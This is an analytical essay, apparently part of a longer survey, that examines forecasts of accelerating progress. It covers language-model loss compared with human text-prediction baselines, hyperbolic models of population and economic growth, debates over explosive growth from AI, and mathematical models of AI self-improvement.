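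Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off eventually, because it can't fall below the entropy of the language. They also found that two of their laws contradicted each other. The most efficient way to use extra compute (C) was to spend most of it on a bigger model, so the amount of training text grew only as about C^0.26. With so little text, the loss could fall no faster than about C^−0.03 under the data law, but the compute law predicted that it would fall as C^−0.05. The two curves met at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The researchers conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language. Their text averaged 4.3 characters per token, so this comes to 0.57 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower figure.

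Kaplan and colleagues warned that the point where the two curves meet could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and later work has undermined their conjecture. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), later researchers found that Kaplan and colleagues had misestimated their exponents, partly because their models were small. They concluded that developers should increase text and parameters equally, so that each grows as the square root of compute. The data law then lets the loss fall as C^−0.0475, almost exactly as fast as the compute law. Because the two curves are nearly parallel, the point where they meet can't be used to estimate the entropy of language.

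GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, continued the trend. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that this trend could lead to general intelligence. His argument depends on what a model must learn at each stage. A model that guesses at random among all possible bytes needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. By then the model has learned the common patterns, and it can improve further only by learning rarer and subtler ones.

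In one of Gwern's examples, Janelle ate ice cream because "she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", so it needs one extra bit to encode the word. The sentence has 73 characters, so understanding the pronoun saves only 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern concluded that the last bits are the deepest, because a model can save them only by reasoning about cause and effect, other people's intentions and how the world works. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny that a model which predicted text as well as a person truly understood it.

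Gwern also had doubts about this argument, which he compared to a magic trick. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but this doesn't show that training will ever reach that loss. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or the model might keep memorising facts and never need to reason. He thought GPT-3's success made these worries less serious.

### GPT-3 had already passed 0.7 bits

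Gwern calculated GPT-3's loss as 1.73 nats per token, using a curve fitted to its training compute. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts this to 2.50 bits per token. A token is about four characters long, so this is about 0.62 bits per character, or 0.58 with the 4.3 characters per token in Kaplan and colleagues' text. *LLMZip* (2023) also divides bits per token by characters per token to estimate an upper limit on the entropy of English.

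By this calculation, GPT-3 had already beaten Gwern's human baseline when he wrote the essay. He seems to have missed this because he was mixing several units. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the improvement was only 25 per cent.

Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, which puts people at 0.86 nats per token, or 0.31 bits per character at four characters per token. Reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He estimated that this might happen in 2027 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, or that it would cost about a billion dollars by 2038 if the price of a given performance halved every 16 months. His other baseline is more than twice as high and implies that GPT-3 already predicted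 text better than people.

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked where human performance would fall on GPT-3's curves. He suspected that he himself would predict random internet text about as well as GPT-2 and much worse than GPT-3. If so, he wrote, he would expect advanced AI somewhat later than he otherwise would. The threshold argument implies the opposite, but his conclusion makes sense. If a model can predict text better than people and still be far less capable than they are, matching them at prediction is weaker evidence that human-level AI is near.

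In 2021 Matthew Barnett used the same threshold to forecast when language models would reach human level. He fitted straight lines to the record scores over time on several standard collections of text and extended them to Shannon's 0.6 bits. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was the end of 2024, but one collection gave 2034. He concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s, and expected it to automate a great deal of work. He acknowledged that a model that reached the true entropy of English would predict text better than any person. GPT-3 had already reached about 0.6 bits, although on different text, so his target was closer than his method suggested.

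### People against models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to test people and modern models on the same ordinary web text. It used two online games. In the first, players guessed the most likely next token at each point in a passage, then saw the right one. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent right on the same collection of text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, all scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

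The models split words into tokens in ways that players had not studied, which put people at a disadvantage. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. They weren't sure whether this was because these tokens were more natural or because the filter also removed rare names, which models know much better than people do.

The second game measured probabilities, which are what models learn to predict. People can't state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 players saw two candidates, the true next token and one that GPT-2 had generated, and chose one of 11 percentages for how likely the first candidate was to be the true one. Let r be a candidate's probability divided by the true token's. The true token's probability is then 1 divided by the sum of r over all candidates, including the true token. For example, if one rival is as likely as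 the true token and two others are half as likely, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the true token has a probability of 1/3. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the full sum from a small sample of rivals.

People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is less reliable than the first, because it comes from only 120 passages and 1,640 comparisons, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are bad at expressing their beliefs as exact percentages. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded only that people's loss is probably high.

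They also traced the source of a figure that had made GPT-3 look worse than people. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. A 2020 presentation gave perplexities of 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans. The human figure came from researchers who had asked people to rate how human some sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings for a few weak models, and extended it far beyond the data, without measuring how well people predict the next word.

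### What crossing the threshold showed

By 2022, language models had reached or passed every human baseline that rested on a direct measurement.

| Proposed human level | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | 1.3 bits per character | Hutter Prize record 0.93; GPT-3 about 0.62 |
| Gwern's first baseline | 0.7 bits per character | GPT-3 about 0.62 |
| Hutter's contest and Barnett | 0.6 bits per character | GPT-3 between 0.58 and 0.62 |
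| Players in the first game | 29% of tokens right | GPT-3 56% |

Although some people saw GPT-3 as the start of a takeoff, it could do few jobs unaided, and the world economy didn't suddenly speed up. The thresholds were wrong in some way, and there are three plausible explanations.

People may predict text better than the experiments show. Speakers of a language have a sense of what is likely, but may be unable to express it as a guess or a bet. Shannon's figures also come from old books and manuals in a 27-character alphabet, so they are only roughly comparable with a model's score on web pages. Errors of this kind explain why the baselines range from 0.31 to 1.3 bits. They don't easily explain the factor-of-two difference in the first game, where people and models saw similar text and gave the same kind of answer.

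Average loss can also hide poor performance on the tokens that require reasoning. Suppose one token in a hundred requires reasoning, and a person gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent while a model gives it 10 per cent. The model's loss on that token is 3.2 bits higher, which adds only 0.03 bits per token to its average. It can make up the difference by giving the right answer a 2 per cent higher probability on each of the other 99, for example 51 per cent instead of 50. A model trained on most of the internet can easily do this with its knowledge of names, dates and stock phrases, and so match or beat a person's average while being much worse at reasoning.

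If understanding improves a model's score by only ten-thousandths of a bit, as Gwern argued, a score accurate to a tenth of a bit can't show whether the model understands. He assumed that a model would run out of easy ways to improve its score before it reached the human score, but people don't use all of those easy ways themselves. Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in what models can do.

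Predicting text is a different skill from writing it well or solving problems. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the continuations someone might write. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that a model can beat people at prediction and still plan badly, and that it may predict better because it stores more general knowledge. Good prediction can also conflict with competence. Barnett observed that if a prompt announces a proof of a famous unsolved conjecture, the most likely continuation is a crank's proof, even if a correct one exists. Developers now also train models on whether their answers are right, which can improve their reasoning without making them better at predicting web pages.

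The hidden hard tokens and the difference between prediction and competence probably explain more than faulty baselines do. But Gwern was right that models would get better at reasoning as they grew and their loss fell. Bits per character therefore remain useful for comparing models trained on similar text, although the human score doesn't mark a threshold for general intelligence.

Even if the threshold is correct, it does not imply any particular rate of progress before or after it. If compute grows fivefold a year, the loss under Kaplan and colleagues' law falls by about 8 per cent a year, both before and after it passes the human score. The loss must eventually level off near the entropy of the text, so the curve can only get flatter. Someone who expects a takeoff after the threshold needs a further premise, such as that a model at that level could speed up AI research.

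### STEM compression

The futurist John Smart uses "STEM compression" to mean that leading systems get more and more computation out of less space, time, energy and matter (STEM), an idea unrelated to text compression. He sees this trend in the history of life and technology, from cells to brains to computer chips, and expects it to continue until advanced civilisations withdraw into extremely small and dense forms. Chips fit his description, since engineers have made their parts smaller, faster and more efficient for decades. But AI developers have used this efficiency to do far more calculations, and their largest machines take up more space and use more power every year. Smart's trend also has no level that corresponds to human intelligence, so it offers no threshold to test.

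## The long-run growth of population and the world economy

The longest numerical record of acceleration measures human population rather than technology. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on that date. The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. But the curve had described the past very well, and economists later found a plausible reason for it that applies to the whole economy. The pattern broke down in the 1960s, and economists still disagree about whether AI could restart it.

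### The doomsday curve

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does when fruit flies fill a milk bottle, and this assumption leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so it may grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the equation

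N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbolic law with φ = 2, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. The estimates typically lay within 7 per cent of the curve.

The end date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming an exact day was a joke. The day was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe people would multiply to infinity. He wanted readers to think about birth control, and the paper proposed that society keep its population steady by reducing the average family to just above two children.

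Some academics wrote to *Science* to call the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). For thirty years, population figures seemed to contradict these critics. The equation gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, and the actual numbers were 3.0 and 5.3 billion. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the equation's figures only around 1993. For 2020 the equation gives more than 25 billion people.

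The growth rate had peaked much earlier. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1 per cent in 1968, while Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), which uses newer United Nations estimates, puts it at 2.3 per cent in 1963. The rate is now 0.9 per cent. Population stayed ahead of the curve for so long because it was growing by about 2 per cent a year in 1960, when the equation required only 1.5. Anyone who checked the forecast against total population would have noticed the slowdown about thirty years late.

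### More people, more ideas

The engineers had no economic theory of why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that many people can use an idea at once. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all.

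He combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population. Let A be the level of technology, p the population and s the share of output that goes to land, which is fixed in quantity. Output per person is then A/p^s. When people live above subsistence, their numbers grow until crowding brings them back down to it, so p^s has to rise in step with A. In percentage terms, population therefore grows 1/s times as fast as technology. If inventions per person are constant, technology grows at the rate A′/A = gp, where g measures how inventive people are. Together these give

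p′/p = (g/s)p.

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic law again.

Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In the line that fits them best, the annual growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people and is close to zero at zero population. The table applies that slope to some of his dates and to the present.

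| Year | Population | Growth per year from Kremer's slope | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 4.3% | 0.9% |

The slope works well from about 1500 to the middle of the twentieth century, badly in 5000 BC, and not at all now.

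Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, had faster technological change. By 1500 the Old World was ahead of the Americas, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania. His theory implies this order, and the comparison doesn't depend on guesses about ancient growth rates. But only a handful of such societies exist, and large continents also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

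His simple model assumes that inventing never gets harder. Suppose instead that a given percentage improvement takes more work as technology advances, so that A′/A = gp/A^h. With h = 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the number of people needed to keep it growing at the same rate. Because A is proportional to p^s, where s is land's share, the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^(1 − hs). With h = 1 and s = 1/3, it is proportional to p^(2/3). Growth still accelerates as long as hs is less than 1, so ideas getting harder to find does not by itself rule out hyperbolic growth.

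### How many years are left

The same reasoning gives a quick way to calculate the date of a mathematical singularity. Suppose output Y grows according to

Y′ = aY^(1+b)

where b is positive. The growth rate is r = Y′/Y = aY^b. When output rises by 1 per cent, r rises by b per cent, and since output rises by r a year,

r′ = br².

This means that 1/r falls by exactly b every year. It reaches zero, and the growth rate reaches infinity, after

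1/(b × r) years.

If output grows at a rate r of 3 per cent a year and b is 0.5, 1/r starts at 33.3 and falls by 0.5 a year, so output would reach infinity in about 67 years. For population in 1960, Kremer's slope gives a growth rate of 1.6 per cent with b = 1. Population would then reach infinity 63 years later, in 2023, which is within the engineers' margin of error.

The formula applies only if the economy is growing at the rate the law gives for its size. Otherwise, a forecaster can get quite different dates from the economy's size and from its growth rate.

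### Roodman's random histories

Roodman fitted this kind of law to output instead of population because he thought output was a better guide to how much a society can innovate. His figures start in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times the $400 a year that the economic historian Angus Maddison considered bare subsistence. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so for most of the period the output figures are largely population figures multiplied by a constant. Roodman left out the earlier million years, which Kremer had used, because those numbers are even more conjectural.

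Roodman added randomness to his model because a smooth curve cannot represent events like the Black Death or the fall of Rome. In the model, output grows at a rate that depends on its size, plus a random shock. Each shock changes the size from which the next step starts, so a plague or lucky invention can affect everything that follows. This method also works better with unevenly spaced data, which in this case are 5,000 years apart at the start and nine years apart at the end. He also hoped it would make infinite output a possible outcome of the model rather than an inevitable one.

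Roodman ran thousands of simulated histories from 10,000 BC, and nearly all of them eventually exploded, with a median date of 1527. The timing varied enormously. Of twenty that he plotted, one exploded by 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000. When he started from the actual output of 2019, the median date became 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. That range covers the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong.

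Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to data from before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the equation predicted from earlier history. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts. If the equation were right, the highs and lows would be scattered at random instead of coming in runs.

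Roodman's 2047 date is based on the size of the economy and does not account for how slowly the economy has been growing for its size. His curve passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies a b of about 0.56 and a growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. An economy on this curve would have grown by more than 6 per cent in 2019 and by 8 or 9 per cent in 2026, but the real economy grows by roughly 3 per cent. Putting 3 per cent into the formula with the same b moves the singularity to the middle of the 2080s, and even that date assumes that growth starts accelerating again now.

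### Why growth theory allows an explosion

Curve fitting alone would be a weak argument, so Roodman also looked at economists' models of growth. In the standard one, developed by Robert Solow, an economy invests part of its output in machines and skills. Technology improves at a constant rate that the model doesn't explain, and this keeps growth steady. Roodman asked what happens if societies also invest in technology, as they do in reality.

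His example starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again. If each generation adds an amount equal to its output to every input, the inputs go from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, and output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. Growth is explosive here because output also adds to technology. If technology stays at 1, output goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

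Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, because real innovations take time to spread, and a process with delays produces very large numbers but never an infinite one. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated boom turned into a collapse. He concluded that the human economy is unstable over the long run, and that some sort of explosion would follow if the old pattern continued, most plausibly through AI. This seems a fair reading of the theory, which gives reasons to doubt that 3 per cent growth will last forever, but hardly any reason to expect a change in 2047 rather than at another date, or a boom rather than a collapse.

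### A few sudden jumps

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes much the same history as three eras of exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) instead of a hyperbola. It uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, with newer figures for prehistoric population. In each era, the economy grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before.

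On this account, growth should be steady in the middle of an era, as it has been in recent decades, and a jump might come next. If output now doubles about every twenty years, growth a hundred times faster would double it about every ten weeks. Hanson's own extrapolation gave a doubling time of about two weeks. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he thought that anyone who took the pattern seriously could hardly avoid concluding that such a change might come within the next century.

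That conclusion depends on whether the next transition will resemble the earlier ones, and his series includes only two, the beginnings of farming and of industry. Two cases can suggest that jumps happen, but they are a poor basis for predicting the date or size of a third. Hanson himself wrote that the evidence only weakly suggests a new era.

The two accounts differ most about the thousands of years between the beginning of farming and the industrial revolution, which is also the period with the worst data. If growth follows a hyperbola, the growth rate should have risen throughout that period as population rose, whereas if Hanson is right, it should have stayed roughly constant.

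In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined those data, including archaeological records that economists had not used. He found very little support for the claim that growth rates have risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. He was confident that growth increased in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he was confident about almost nothing else in its long-run history.

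The figures in Kremer's own table support him. Population grew by 0.07 per cent a year after 4000 BC, when there were 7 million people, and slightly more slowly, by 0.06 per cent, after AD 1, when there were 170 million, 24 times as many. The rates do not begin a clear rise until after about AD 1000, and even then the Mongol invasions and the Black Death interrupted it.

Errors in the ancient estimates could hide or create almost any trend. If the population was between 120 and 240 million in AD 1 and 265 million in 1000, the average annual growth rate was between 0.01 and 0.08 per cent. A twofold uncertainty in population becomes an eightfold uncertainty in the growth rate. The estimates are largely informed guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas both Kremer and Roodman used, joked that they had not often pulled their numbers out of the sky.

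In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Roodman agreed that the data are so bad that advanced statistics may give no more insight than a verbal argument. He still defended using such statistics, arguing that if someone just draws a curve and calls the rest error, any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A model that specifies how errors arise and carry forward can fail a test, as his own did for the industrial revolution.

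Garfinkel's criticism weakens the hyperbola more than the idea behind it, because Kremer's comparison of isolated societies and the economic reasoning about ideas don't depend on accurate figures for 4000 BC. But anybody who cites "twelve thousand years of acceleration" as evidence is relying on only the last five hundred or so, and a single change over a few centuries is much less like a law than acceleration over twelve thousand years would be.

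### How the loop opened

Kremer described a feedback loop in which more people produce more technology, which then supports more people. The second part of this loop stopped working in the twentieth century, because people had fewer children as they became richer.

According to Our World in Data, women had many children before modern medicine, but many of the children died, so population grew by only about 0.04 per cent a year up to 1700. Then child mortality fell while families stayed large, and population grew very fast. Later, families became smaller and growth slowed. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. The fast growth comes from the delay between the fall in deaths and the fall in births, and it can happen only once. According to Popular Science, death rates can fall only so far, and parents whose children survive tend to have fewer of them.

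Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The current figure is close to the one that von Foerster and his colleagues thought only deliberate population control could achieve. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

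Kremer's full model includes this break. Population can grow only so fast, because people can have only so many children. As technological progress speeds up, technology eventually grows faster than population, and income per person starts to rise above subsistence. If richer people choose smaller families, population growth then falls and the loop ends, without famine or environmental collapse. The hyperbola's failure therefore counts less against the theory than it seems to, although Kremer wrote in 1993, when the slowdown was already clear.

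In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander argued that technological progress had depended on turning growth into more people, some of whom became researchers. In his account, when population growth slowed, the supply of new researchers slowed too. The machines of the industrial revolution partly made up for slower population growth, but they could not do research.

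The break appears slightly later in world output than in population. *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling of output took after AD 1. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took more than 20. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise concludes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend.

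The date fits Alexander's explanation but can't confirm it, because other explanations also fit the 1970s, including oil prices, the end of post-war rebuilding and the exhaustion of some great inventions. Output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up and partly because a growing share of people work in research, but neither trend can continue forever.

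The equation A′/A = gR/A^h, where A is technology and R is the number of researchers, describes growth when the loop stays open. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if R grows h times as fast as A. With h = 3 and 3 per cent more researchers every year, technology improves by 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology's growth rate falls toward zero. A world whose population peaks in the 2080s would therefore be heading for slower growth, unless something other than people can do research.

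### Could AI close it again?

AI might allow economic growth to accelerate, because a richer society can buy more computers even though it doesn't have more children. If AI systems can do what researchers and other workers do, more output pays for more AI workers, who produce more ideas and more output. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy centres on this argument. It defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years.

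He put the probability of explosive growth before 2100 at more than 10 per cent. This combined a chance of over 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of over 30 per cent that explosive growth follows if it does. Without such AI, he was inclined to expect growth to slow down. His forecast is more modest than Roodman's curve, which makes an explosion this century practically certain, and it depends much more on what AI can do than on the historical pattern of growth.

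One objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, their figures imply an h of about 3. This is a serious problem when the number of researchers grows slowly, but less so if it can grow as fast as the economy. Growth then accelerates as long as hs is below 1. This is the same condition as in Kremer's model, except that s is now the share of output that goes to land and anything else that investment can't increase. If that share is 10 per cent, hs is about 0.3. The share would have to reach about a third to stop the acceleration.

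Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may be held back by whatever is essential and hard to improve. Suppose that making something takes ten hours of human work, and machines take over nine of them at almost no cost. Each worker can then make at most ten times as much, however good the machines become, because the tenth hour remains. A tenfold gain spread over twenty years is growth of 12 per cent a year, which would be very fast but well below Davidson's threshold of 30 per cent. Sustaining 30 per cent growth would require the human hours per unit to halve every 2.6 years.

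Davidson replies that the objection applies only while some essential tasks still need people. If AI and robots can do all of them, no human work is left to hold back growth. The logic is right, but it means AI must be able to do far more before the objection stops applying. An AI that can write software and prove theorems does not remove the need to pour concrete, run a two-year clinical trial or get planning permission. These tasks may be a small part of the economy now, but they could still limit its growth once everything else is cheap.

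Economists also point out that electricity, mass education and computers did not raise growth per person in the richest countries above its steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for long. Defenders of explosive growth answer that none of these could replace an inventor, so none could start a cycle in which higher output leads to more invention, which raises output again. The steady record is still a reason for caution, because people expected several of those technologies to speed up growth permanently too.

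Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the main objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the difficulty of finding ideas. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He assumed that AI would profitably take over about 5 per cent of tasks in that time and invent nothing important. The two conclusions are compatible, because Acemoglu's forecast is about the tools of 2024 and does not cover AI that could do nearly everything.

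*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, measures how much past automation contributed to American growth, then models an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In the model, growth accelerates for the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 per cent higher in 2060, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. The result depends on machines taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. If AI makes that pace much faster, for instance by speeding up AI research, growth accelerates sooner. William Nordhaus has proposed tests that could show from economic data whether this is happening.

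## Machines that improve machines

A feedback loop in which machines improve machines could be shortest in AI research, because the results can be used directly in the next round of research. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion was an early version of this idea. It differs from arguments based on charts, because extending a trend line requires assuming that the causes of past growth will continue, whereas a feedback loop is itself a cause of growth. If better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, progress can accelerate even after a long period of steady growth. The argument would fail if improvements became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them, or if each round needed time, chips or data that more capable AI couldn't supply.

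People usually call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong it must be to qualify. According to a research note from METR (2026), some use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to its own improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for growth faster than exponential. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense started years ago.

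### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the loop into a pair of equations. He considered a world in which machines can do the work of computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If people spend R on machines each year, then

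c′ = Rx

x′ = acx

The first equation means that machines join the community as fast as the budget can buy them. The second means that computing per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that x doubles every four years while c is 1, and every two years once c reaches 2. Together the equations give

c′ = R + a(c² − 1)/2.

Because c grows at a rate that rises with the square of c, its growth becomes hyperbolic. If R is 1, the yearly budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices, and c reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. A budget 100 times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long because the falling price of computing soon matters more than the budget.

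Solomonoff wrote that an infinity like this one usually means the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, because past drops in price had required a series of radically new technologies. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years. He compared the shock to presenting people with relativity, cars, aeroplanes, fission, lasers and computers in a single year.

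The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose AI does all the research that improves computers, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Together, the doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

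Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Date without a minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 4 | 16 | year 3.75 | year 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | year 3.88 | year 4 |
| 6 | 64 | year 3.94 | year 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | year 3.996 | year 5.25 |
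| 20 | about 1 million | two minutes before year 4 | year 7.75 |

From the fourth doubling on, speed doubles four times a year, so it grows 16-fold every year. This growth is only exponential, so it never reaches infinity. The two histories are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so nobody could tell from the record up to that point which one was under way.

The roboticist Hans Moravec studied similar equations in 1999 and 2003. According to Ord, he found that a singularity doesn't require speed to double in every round. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first round's time, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into about 1.64 times the length of the first round.

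*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) divides the process into two stages. At first, human engineers with a fixed intelligence I improve AI, and its level A grows exponentially according to A′ = kIA. Once A reaches I, AI improves itself, so A replaces I and the equation becomes the hyperbolic law, A′ = kA². Kendiukhov used processor performance as a measure of AI and assumed that it doubles every 18 months. If human intelligence is 100 times the present level of AI, the first stage takes about 10 years and the second takes 2.16 years, which puts the singularity around 2032. A tenfold error in the estimate of human intelligence moves the date by only five years.

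The exponent matters much more. Changing A² to A^1.1, with the same growth rate at the switch, lengthens the second stage from 2.16 years to about 22. If the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, the model gives Kurzweil's double-exponential law and no singularity. Growth before the switch is exponential in all three cases, so past data can't show which one is right. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and suggests watching for early acceleration while AI is still only helping its engineers.

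### Whether research outruns difficulty

Kendiukhov's hyperbolic case assumes that improvements never get harder to find. Economists relax this assumption with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive they are. The exponent λ measures how much output rises as researchers are added. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower, and at 0.5 doubling their number raises output by only 41 per cent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as h did in the equation for human researchers.

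When people do the research, a better technology doesn't directly create more researchers, so any β above zero slows growth unless someone keeps hiring. AI changes this. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that a stock of chips C can run CA artificial researchers. Substituting CA for L gives

A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Progress is therefore proportional to A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies their output by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find by a factor of 2^β. If λ exceeds β, r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, growth slows.

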